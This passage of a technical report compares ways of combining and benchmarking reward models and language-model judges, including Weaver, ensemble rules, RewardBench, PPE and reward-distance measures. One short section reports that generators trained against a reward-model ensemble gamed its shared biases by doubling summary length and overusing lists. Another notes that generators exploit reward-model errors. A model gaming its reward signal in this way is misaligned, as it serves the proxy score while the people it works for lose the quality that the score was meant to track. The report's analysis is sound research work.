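cᵢⱼ = π(1 − π) · (tᵢ − fᵢ) · (tⱼ − fⱼ)

Multiplying c₁₂ by c₁₃ and dividing by c₂₃ removes scorers 2 and 3:

(t₁ − f₁)² = c₁₂ · c₁₃ / (c₂₃ · π(1 − π))

Suppose half of the responses are correct and the scorers vote yes on 50%, 55% and 45% of them. Scorers 1 and 2 both vote yes on 33.5%, scorers 1 and 3 on 28.5%, and scorers 2 and 3 on 27%. Then c₁₂ = 0.335 − 0.50 · 0.55 = 0.06, and in the same way c₁₃ = 0.06 and c₂₃ = 0.0225. This gives

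(t₁ − f₁)² = 0.06 · 0.06 / (0.0225 · 0.25) = 0.64

so t₁ − f₁ is 0.8. Together with the 50% share of yes votes, this means that scorer 1 votes yes on 90% of correct responses and 10% of incorrect ones. The same steps give 70% and 40% for scorer 2, and 60% and 30% for scorer 3. (The square root could also be −0.8, which would make all three scorers worse than chance. The counts fit both solutions, so the method has to assume that most scorers are better than chance.)

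Bayes' rule combines the votes:

odds that the response is correct = π/(1 − π) · product over scorers of P(vote | correct) / P(vote | incorrect)

Suppose response A gets a yes from scorer 1 only, and response B gets a yes from scorers 2 and 3 only. For A, the odds are

1 · (0.9/0.1) · (0.3/0.6) · (0.4/0.7) ≈ 2.57

or a 72% chance of being correct. For B, the chance is 28%. A simple count of votes would pick B, but Weaver picks A. A missing vote causes no difficulty here, because its factor can be left out.

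### When scorers share errors

Now suppose scorers 2 and 3 tend to make the same mistakes. Each is exactly as accurate as before, but they both vote yes on 37% of responses instead of 27%. The formulas treat the extra agreement as evidence of accuracy:

| Scorer | Yes on correct, true | Yes on incorrect, true | Yes on correct, estimated | Yes on incorrect, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 67% | 33% |
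| 2 | 70% | 40% | 90% | 20% |
| 3 | 60% | 30% | 80% | 10% |

The best scorer now appears to be the worst. If the extra agreement is the same for correct and incorrect responses, A's true chance of being correct is 79% and B's is 21%. The method estimates 5% for A and 95% for B, so it picks B, even though A is more likely to be correct. Weaver's rule for dropping scorers wouldn't help, since scorers 2 and 3 vote yes about half the time.

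These pairwise counts do not reveal the problem, because the equations still have an exact solution. With four or more scorers, shared errors can be detectable. *FUSE* (Lee, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses a check based on triples of votes. Under conditional independence, the three-way covariance of scorers i, j and k, divided by the covariance of i and j, depends only on k. If the ratio for a given k changes with the choice of i and j, the assumption is false. The method chooses each scorer's threshold to make these ratios as constant as possible, which requires no labels.

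Conditional independence seems to fail in practice. Lee and colleagues used the data from the Weaver experiments to test an older formula that relies fully on this assumption. The formula did worse than a plain average of the scores in seven of ten settings.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues report average correlations of only 0.02 to 0.04 between their scorers and treat this as a sign of diversity. But accurate scorers must agree fairly often, since they all track the same truth, so such low correlations would suggest that many of the scorers barely track correctness.

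### How much Weaver gains

In the main experiment, Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 responses to each question, and 33 reward models and judges with 7 to 72 billion parameters scored them. Their individual success rates at picking a correct response differed by up to 37.5 percentage points according to the paper's text, though its table gives ranges of 27 to 41 points, depending on the benchmark and model size. Weighting should help when scorers are this unequal, and weights fitted to the full set of labels beat plain averaging by up to 11.2 points. But fitting supervised weights to 1% of the labels reduced accuracy by 20.1% on average. Weaver is meant for cases with few labels, since it needs them only for π and the thresholds.

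The table shows average accuracy on four benchmarks: MATH500, GPQA Diamond and two sets of exam questions. Lee and colleagues later reran the comparison on the same data and provided Weaver with labels for 5% of the questions.

| Method | Saad-Falcon and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One response | 68.4% | 68.2% |
| Most common answer | 72.2% | 72.6% |
| Plain average, ten reward models | 69.1% | – |
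| Plain average, all suitable scorers | – | 82.4% |
| Weaver | 87.7% | 85.7% |
| FUSE | – | 85.7% |
| At least one correct response in 100 | 91.9% | 90.5% |

Weaver's lead over averaging was almost 19 points when the average covered the ten reward models that rank highest on RewardBench, but only about 3 when it covered the full collection. Most of Weaver's improvement over a single response therefore comes from having many scorers, and a smaller part from the estimated weights. The difference between Weaver's two results comes entirely from GPQA Diamond, where it scored 72.1% in the first paper and 64.1% in the rerun.

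Combining different models also works better than asking one model repeatedly. Giving the best judge five different prompts and combining its verdicts lowered accuracy from 90.2% to 88.1% on MATH500 and from 61.1% to 57.2% on GPQA. Combining the five most accurate judges raised accuracy to 93.4% on MATH500 and 65.2% on GPQA.

Running 33 scorers on every response takes far more computation than writing the responses. Saad-Falcon and colleagues therefore trained a model with about 400 million parameters to predict Weaver's probability from the question and response. On held-out GPQA Diamond questions, it kept 98.2% of Weaver's accuracy (the abstract gives 98.7%). The paper reports that the small model cuts scoring computation by 99.97%, but its figures per question, 35.35 and 1.01 exaFLOPs, imply 97%. The second figure may include the computation used to write the responses. The small model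 outputs a single number on one scale, but it also learns to reproduce Weaver's mistakes.

### Mean, minimum and penalties for disagreement

Simpler rules are common when all the scorers are reward models. A developer can take the mean score or, more cautiously, the lowest. A third rule subtracts the standard deviation across scorers from the mean, so a response gets a lower score when the scorers disagree on it.

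The cautious rules are sensitive to offsets. Suppose scorer 1 scores response A at 4 and response B at 2, while scorer 2 scores A at 1 and B at 2. In the last two columns, both of scorer 2's scores are 5 higher.

| Rule | A | B | A, with offset | B, with offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.5 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Minimum | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

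The mean picks A both times. The two cautious rules switch from B to A, although neither scorer's preference between the responses has changed.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem by adding a small penalty to the training loss, proportional to the square of r(x, y_w) + r(x, y_l). The penalty pulls the average score of each training pair towards zero. Scorers trained on the same pairs then have similar offsets, so their scores can be meaningfully compared when taking the minimum.

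In one study, researchers trained 25 reward models per task by fine-tuning five from each of five pretraining runs. The pretraining runs differed only in their random seed, which also determined the sample of pretraining text. The researchers then combined the scores of five models at a time to select the best of N candidate summaries. When they averaged the scores of the largest models, the selected summaries beat the original generator's 90.0% of the time if the five models came from different pretraining runs and 87.3% if they came from the same run, compared with 85.3% for a single reward model. The choice of rule for combining scores mattered less. The mean was usually at or near the top, and the minimum generally did worse than the other rules.

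Reward models that share a pretraining run also share errors. When one reward model picked the best of N responses, others from the same run overrated its picks more than models from different runs did. This problem affects some of the ensembles that take the least compute to build. The ensemble members in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) all start from one pretrained model and differ only in their last layer and the training examples they see. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) puts ten reward heads on a single frozen model. The ten scores for a response still had an average variance above 4, but that variance includes differences between the heads' offsets, and no head can detect a flaw that the shared hidden state doesn't encode.

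Pretraining the reward models separately didn't prevent every shared error. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained generators against the combined scores, summaries doubled in length, and the share of assistant answers formatted as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the preference data. All the reward models in the ensemble rewarded these habits, so there was little disagreement to penalize.

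### How many independent votes a panel contains

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured shared errors among nine language models from seven developers. In three of the tests the models judged how sentences relate to each other, for example whether one follows from another, and the correct answer was the majority choice of 100 people. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, k judges are worth about

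effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) · φ)

On the first test φ was 0.39, so nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. As k grows, the formula approaches 1/φ, so even a thousand similar judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6 independent ones. The last column below shows the simulated accuracy of judges with the same error rates but independent errors.

| Test | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Predicted if independent |
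|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Even when all nine judges agreed on an MNLI item, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Using judges from different developers didn't make them independent, because the three most strongly correlated pairs each came from two different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

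Better weighting recovered little of the lost accuracy. Kohli tried the Dawid-Skene method, which, like Weaver, infers each judge's error rates from patterns of agreement. It scored 70.7% on MNLI, below a simple majority vote. On AlphaNLI it closed 10.5% of the gap to the independent prediction, the best result of any stable method on the four tests.

### When one scorer is enough

A combination of scorers can be less accurate than its best member even when all the errors are independent. If three scorers are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time, their majority vote is right only 79% of the time, because the two weak scorers can outvote the strong one. With the right weights, the combination would always follow the strong scorer. Three scorers that are each right 80% of the time reach 90% by majority vote.

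Two experiments by Lee and colleagues show both situations. In the first, seven models scored 50 responses to each of 649 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many subjects. Choosing a response at random gave a correct answer 52.1% of the time. Choosing by the plain average of the scores did slightly worse (51.4%), as did Weaver (51.2%), while the best single scorer got 53.5% and FUSE 54.3%. The second used 123 olympiad mathematics problems and nine scorers that were similar in strength and made nearly independent errors. The plain average got 63.8%, ahead of both Weaver (62.1%) and the best single scorer (59.7%). Most of these differences are small enough to be partly chance.

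In all of these comparisons, the researchers needed labels to identify the best single scorer. A public leaderboard is a poor substitute for those labels. In the Weaver experiments, the reward model that ranked highest on RewardBench averaged 72.7%, almost ten points below the plain average of the full collection in the rerun.

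## Testing scorers against human and verified judgments

Most leaderboards record only pairwise accuracy, which depends only on the order of a scorer's scores for each prompt. They can therefore rank scorers with incompatible outputs, but a high rank is no evidence that a scorer is calibrated or that its scores are comparable between prompts.

A scorer that doesn't return a single number can still be tested on benchmarks if its output is converted to one. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) trained a model that turns random noise into possible rewards for a response, so that many samples form a distribution. To test it on five benchmarks, they averaged the samples, which discards the spread that distinguishes their design from an ordinary reward model.

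### One test for every design

Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) introduced RewardBench in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*. Its main part has 2,985 pairs of responses covering chat, trick questions, safety and reasoning. The benchmark compares the responses in each pair by their scores if the model has a reward head, or by their log-ratios if it is a DPO model.

In the paper's table of open models, ArmoRM, with eight billion parameters, came first with an overall score of 89.0. Tulu 2 DPO, with 70 billion, scored 76.1. On older preference datasets, ArmoRM's accuracy was 74.3%, while Tulu 2 DPO's was 52.8%, close to chance.

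Two reward models can lose points on safety in RewardBench for opposite reasons, which their average scores don't show. UltraRM-13B scored a refusal above a dangerous answer only 18% of the time, but when a harmless request contained alarming words, it scored a real answer above a refusal 95% of the time. For Qwen1.5-14B-Chat, the figures were 93% and 42%. Chatbots trained with these two models would behave very differently.

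Newer scorers come close to the maximum on RM-Bench, which tests whether a scorer detects subtle errors without favoring a polished style (*RightDiff*, 2026). On the hard pairs, the wrong response has the more attractive style. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists an older 27-billion-parameter Skywork model at 42.1% on these pairs, which is worse than guessing. An eight-billion-parameter successor trained on 40 million pairs reaches 93.5%, and 96.0% on the whole benchmark. Larger judges don't always score higher either. In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026), a judge with 26 billion parameters beat one with 235 billion on RM-Bench.

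### Choosing among four responses

In most of RewardBench 2, scorers must pick the one correct response out of four. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users. Malik and colleagues used programs to check whether responses followed precise instructions, such as "answer without the letter u", and required two language models to agree on whether a factual answer was accurate.

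Scorers typically do about 20 points worse than on the first RewardBench, partly because the correct response must outscore three others. A scorer that orders 90% of pairs correctly would pick the right response 73% of the time (0.9³) if the three comparisons were independent. The real figure should be somewhat higher because all three comparisons use the same score for the correct response.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a judge, led the 2025 table with 77.2%. *Skill-RM* (2026) reports 84.1% for the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B.

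Malik and colleagues also tested whether the benchmark predicts practical results. They used 113 reward models to choose among 16 responses per prompt, and the quality of the chosen responses correlated with the benchmark score at 0.87. The benchmark score was much less predictive of results from PPO training. Reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good generators. Some high-scoring reward models produced much worse generators because they came from a different base model than the generator or were trained on different prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy a top reward model's training recipe instead of using the model itself.

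### Why judges take a different test

A reward model scores each response separately, so its score can't depend on the alternatives. A judge that reads all the responses together can compare them line by line and notice, for instance, where two calculations diverge, but it can also favour whichever response comes first.

The scoring rules differ too. *E-GenRM* (2026), which tests scorers on shopping assistants, counts a judge as correct only if it picks the preferred response in both orders. A judge that guesses at random gets 25% under this rule, and one that always picks the first response gets 0%. A reward model that assigns random scores gets 50%, because swapping the responses doesn't change its scores. One judge's 28.7% is therefore slightly better than chance, although the same result would be well below chance for a reward model.

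On RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues tried two prompts for each judge, one asking for the best of four responses and one asking for a separate rating of each, and reported the better result. They scored reward models only one way. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) shows its judges all four responses in shuffled order and drops the questions with several right answers, so its averages aren't comparable with the official ones.

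A judge's accuracy depends on both its model and its prompt, and the wording of the prompt can matter more than the choice of model. In a test of correctness in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024), Claude 3.5 was right on 68% of pairs with one standard judging prompt and 59% with another. GPT-4o-mini was right on 63% with the better prompt, which is more than Claude 3.5 with the worse one.

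### Does accuracy predict a better generator?

Frick and colleagues built the benchmark Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) to find out which measures of a reward model predict the result of training with it. PPE contains 16,038 human votes on answers from 20 language models, and 2,555 prompts, each with 32 responses that a program can check for correctness.

Nine reward models were each used to train a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each reward model scored 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and DPO trained the copy to prefer the highest-scoring response over another chosen at random. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then cast 12,190 votes on the trained copies and a few unmodified models. The best reward model, Athene-RM-70B, raised Llama's Elo rating from 1178 to 1216. Four of the nine, including the largest, Nemotron-4-340B, lowered it slightly, though these drops were within the margin of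 error.

Pairwise accuracy on the human votes predicted the ratings best. Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 overall, and up to 0.80 when they judged each reward model by its weakest categories. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the ratings. With only nine generators, however, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.95, and the researchers compared many measures before finding the best.

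The study also compared each reward model's ranking of the 20 language models with the human ranking. The correlation between the two rankings (Spearman's or Kendall's) predicted almost nothing about training, probably because errors on single votes average out over thousands of votes, while DPO learns from individual pairs. One judge in the study ordered 62.6% of the pairs correctly and had a rank correlation of 0.94, while another ordered 65.3% correctly but had a rank correlation of only 0.86. The first judge would be the better choice for comparing generators, despite its lower pairwise accuracy.

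One of PPE's measures is the probability that a random correct response outscores a random incorrect one, with responses to all prompts pooled. This measure could have detected offsets, but Frick and colleagues remove them before pooling by applying min-max scaling to each prompt's scores separately.

Other work also finds that a reward model's accuracy does not fully predict how useful it is for training. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) found in synthetic experiments that reward models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in how soon generators exploit their errors. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) reports only a weak correlation between scores on existing benchmarks and the performance of trained generators. Razin and colleagues found that the size of the score gaps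 also matters.

The result can also depend on when training stops. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a generator trained against a specially trained reasoning judge peaked at an Elo of 803 but fell to 501 by step 460. At that step, a generator trained against an off-the-shelf judge of the same size had an Elo of 542.

### Competitions on disputed pairs

A fixed test set may contain few pairs on which two good scorers disagree. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, searched for such pairs. They collected five responses to each of 1,000 prompts and scored them with ten reward models. For each of the 45 pairings of reward models, they selected the ten response pairs on which the two models disagreed most. Claude Sonnet 4 judged which response in each pair was better, and they fitted a Bradley-Terry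 model to the wins to rank the reward models.

The reward models' ranking by how often they agreed with Claude on disputed pairs differs sharply from their ranking on RewardBench 2. The table shows these agreement rates alongside the benchmark results from Malik and colleagues and *Skill-RM*.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Agreement on disputed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 75.8% | 91.6% |
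| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 76.7% | 74.8% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 66.5% | 48.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.2% | 37.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1% | 24.9% |

The agreement rates measure how each reward model compares with the others, although Luo and colleagues interpret them as absolute reliability. When two reward models disagree on a pair, exactly one of them matches Claude, so the rates must average 50% however good the models are. The ten published rates average 49.9%. A rate of 24.9% therefore means that when the model disagreed with one of the other nine on these pairs, the other model usually matched Claude. It does not mean that the model is wrong three quarters of the time.

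Before selecting pairs, the method applies min-max scaling to each reward model's scores over the whole dataset. The scaling preserves the order of the scores, so it can't change any reward model's preference. It can change which pairs enter the competition, because the method selects those with the largest value of

|[s′₁(A) − s′₁(B)] − [s′₂(A) − s′₂(B)]|

where s′₁ and s′₂ are the two models' scaled scores. The scaling divides each model's gaps by the range of its scores. Suppose model 2's scores span 5 points. The last two columns give the size of the disagreement if model 1's scores span 10 points or 20.

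| Pair | Gap, model 1 | Gap, model 2 | Model 1 spans 10 | Model 1 spans 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | −1 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 2 | −3 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

One outlying response that doubles model 1's range would switch the selection from pair 1 to pair 2. This could bias the whole ranking. If one model has a few extreme scores, its other gaps shrink relative to its range, and the selected pairs are mostly those where its opponent's gaps are largest. Models tend to be right more often when their gaps are larger, so the opponent has an advantage. Luo and colleagues don't report the ranges, so it is unclear how much this contributed to Skywork's newer model ranking last.

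On 200 disputed pairs, Claude agreed with the majority of three human experts 94.5% of the time, and the ranking was stable over five runs with different prompts and generators. Neither check tests for a bias caused by the models' score ranges, which could recur in every run.

The disputed pairs may also be useful for training. Fine-tuning a reward model on 4,500 of them reportedly raised its overall score on RewardBench 2 from 56.8% to 59.9%. However, the fine-tuned model's six category scores in the paper average 58.0%, which would make the gain 1.2 points instead of 3.1.

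### Metrics, reward models and different policies

All these benchmarks come from researchers who work on reward models. Gehrmann tested how much of the work on evaluation metrics these researchers overlook, using keywords to classify the citations in up to 300 papers per field per year from 2021 to 2025. Almost 40% of the citations in reward model papers were to their own field, compared with 15–20% in metrics papers. Classifying papers by keyword is crude, but papers that use the word "metric" in passing would make the fields look closer than they are.

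Gehrmann tested CometKiwi, a 2022 translation metric with 550 million parameters, on hard translation pairs from a reward model benchmark that had not included any translation metrics. The table shows how often each scorer picked the translation that people rated higher.

| Translation | CometKiwi | GPT-4o | Aya Expanse 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese | 86% | 80% | 79% |
| English to German | 68% | 61% | 69% |
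| Chinese to English | 59% | 77% | 76% |
| German to English | 59% | 71% | 62% |

CometKiwi beats or nearly matches the larger models on Chinese and German output but is clearly worse on English output. A small metric can therefore be a strong baseline, although this result doesn't show that metrics are better in general.

The other experiment asked whether a summary's claims come from the source article, using 7,793 examples with human labels. A trained metric's scores correlated at 0.59 with the labels, compared with 0.42 to 0.50 for the language-model judges, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The metric had an advantage because it was trained on data from the same collection. The two reasoning judges agreed 89% of the time, more than the 73% agreement between human raters, so they may share errors. Gehrmann also cites a conflicting 2025 result in which judges beat dedicated metrics on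 similar tasks, and concludes that the question is still open.

Gehrmann argues that some reward models are not comparable at all. If one company wants its chatbot to answer questions about drug doses and another wants its chatbot to refuse, their reward models should rank an answer and a refusal in opposite orders. A benchmark with one fixed label would mark one of the models wrong for following its company's policy. Gehrmann therefore doubts the value of general reward model benchmarks.

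Lambert, who worked on both versions of RewardBench, defends such benchmarks on different grounds in VentureBeat's *Your AI models are failing in production*, saying that they let users choose a model by the qualities that matter to them instead of by a single score. This answers part of the objection, because two companies with different refusal policies can still compare their models on mathematics. But the objection still applies to an overall average that includes safety, and to a safety score whose labels contradict a company's policy.

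### Distances between reward functions

Researchers can also compare two reward functions directly, without labels or a leaderboard. Work on this began in reinforcement learning for games and robots, where a reward R(s, a, s′) depends on the current state s, the action a and the next state s′. A shaping term has the form γφ(s′) − φ(s), where φ assigns a number to each state and γ discounts later rewards. Adding this term changes the rewards but never changes which policy, or rule for choosing actions, is best.

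*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), which removes shaping from both rewards and then measures their correlation ρ:

distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

After shaping is removed, the EPIC distance between two rewards is 0 if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant, and 1 if they are exact opposites. EPIC is a pseudometric, meaning it behaves like an ordinary distance except that two different functions can be at distance 0.

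If we treat a complete response as one action, shaping can only add an offset that depends on the prompt. EPIC then amounts to subtracting each prompt's average score and correlating what remains. In the three-prompt example at the start of this report, the distance from the original scores is 0 for the scores with offsets and 0.15 for the logarithms.

A small distance doesn't guarantee the same choices. Suppose two scorers both give −10 to two gibberish responses, but one gives two fluent responses 1 and −1, and the other gives them −1 and 1. The distance is only 0.14, because both scorers put the gibberish far below the fluent responses. That is slightly less than the distance for the logarithms, which changed no winners, yet these two scorers disagree about which fluent response is better, the choice that matters.

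*STARC* (2023) proves a related result for reinforcement learning. A distance between two reward functions is "sound" if a small value guarantees that training on one loses little under the other, relative to the gap between the best and worst possible policies. No distance built like EPIC is sound. These distances limit the loss only relative to the size of the rewards, and large rewards may not affect which policy is better. The paper's own distances, also called STARC, give upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss.

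*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) criticises EPIC for averaging rewards over randomly combined states and actions to remove shaping. Many of these combinations could never occur, so a learned reward has no training examples of them and may be wildly inaccurate there. The paper's alternative, DARD, restricts the average to plausible transitions. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) deals with data that cover only a few of the possible transitions. For text, the same concern is a reason to average over responses from real generators instead of random strings of tokens.

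These distances show how similar two scorers are, but not which one is right.

### Different scores from the same weights

Two copies of the same scorer should be at distance 0, but software settings can make their scores differ. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* began with a user's report that a model's accuracy was 42.9%, 47.6% or 48.0%, depending on whether the software processed one, two or three texts at a time.

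Padding is one source of such differences. Texts in a batch must have the same length, so the software fills the shorter ones with padding tokens. Most reward models compute the score at the end-of-text token, and many use the same token for padding, so the software can take the score from the wrong position. Truncation can also cut off the end-of-text token. In the DeBERTa model family, the batch processing itself was faulty, and five identical copies of a text got scores from −1.98 to −2.74.

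Interconnects turned off truncation and put the padding on the left, which reduced the variation across batch sizes but didn't eliminate it. For a strong reward model on 985 pairs, accuracy was still 76.4% with a batch size of 1 and 77.6% with a batch size of 20. Average scores moved by only about 0.01, but that was enough for a net change of 11 pairs ranked correctly. Small numerical differences matter most when two responses have nearly equal scores. Using 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers also helped but didn't solve the problem.

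The chat template, which marks where the user's message ends and the response begins, affected scores more than accuracy. With the wrong template, one model's average score for preferred responses fell from 3.61 to 2.68, while its accuracy changed by only 1.4 points. The mistake would be hard to notice on a leaderboard that reports accuracy, but a system that accepts only responses scoring above 3 would accept far fewer of them.

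Interconnects expects such causes to introduce an error of 1–3% in most accuracy results. The top six models in the original RewardBench 2 table score within 1.4 points of one another.
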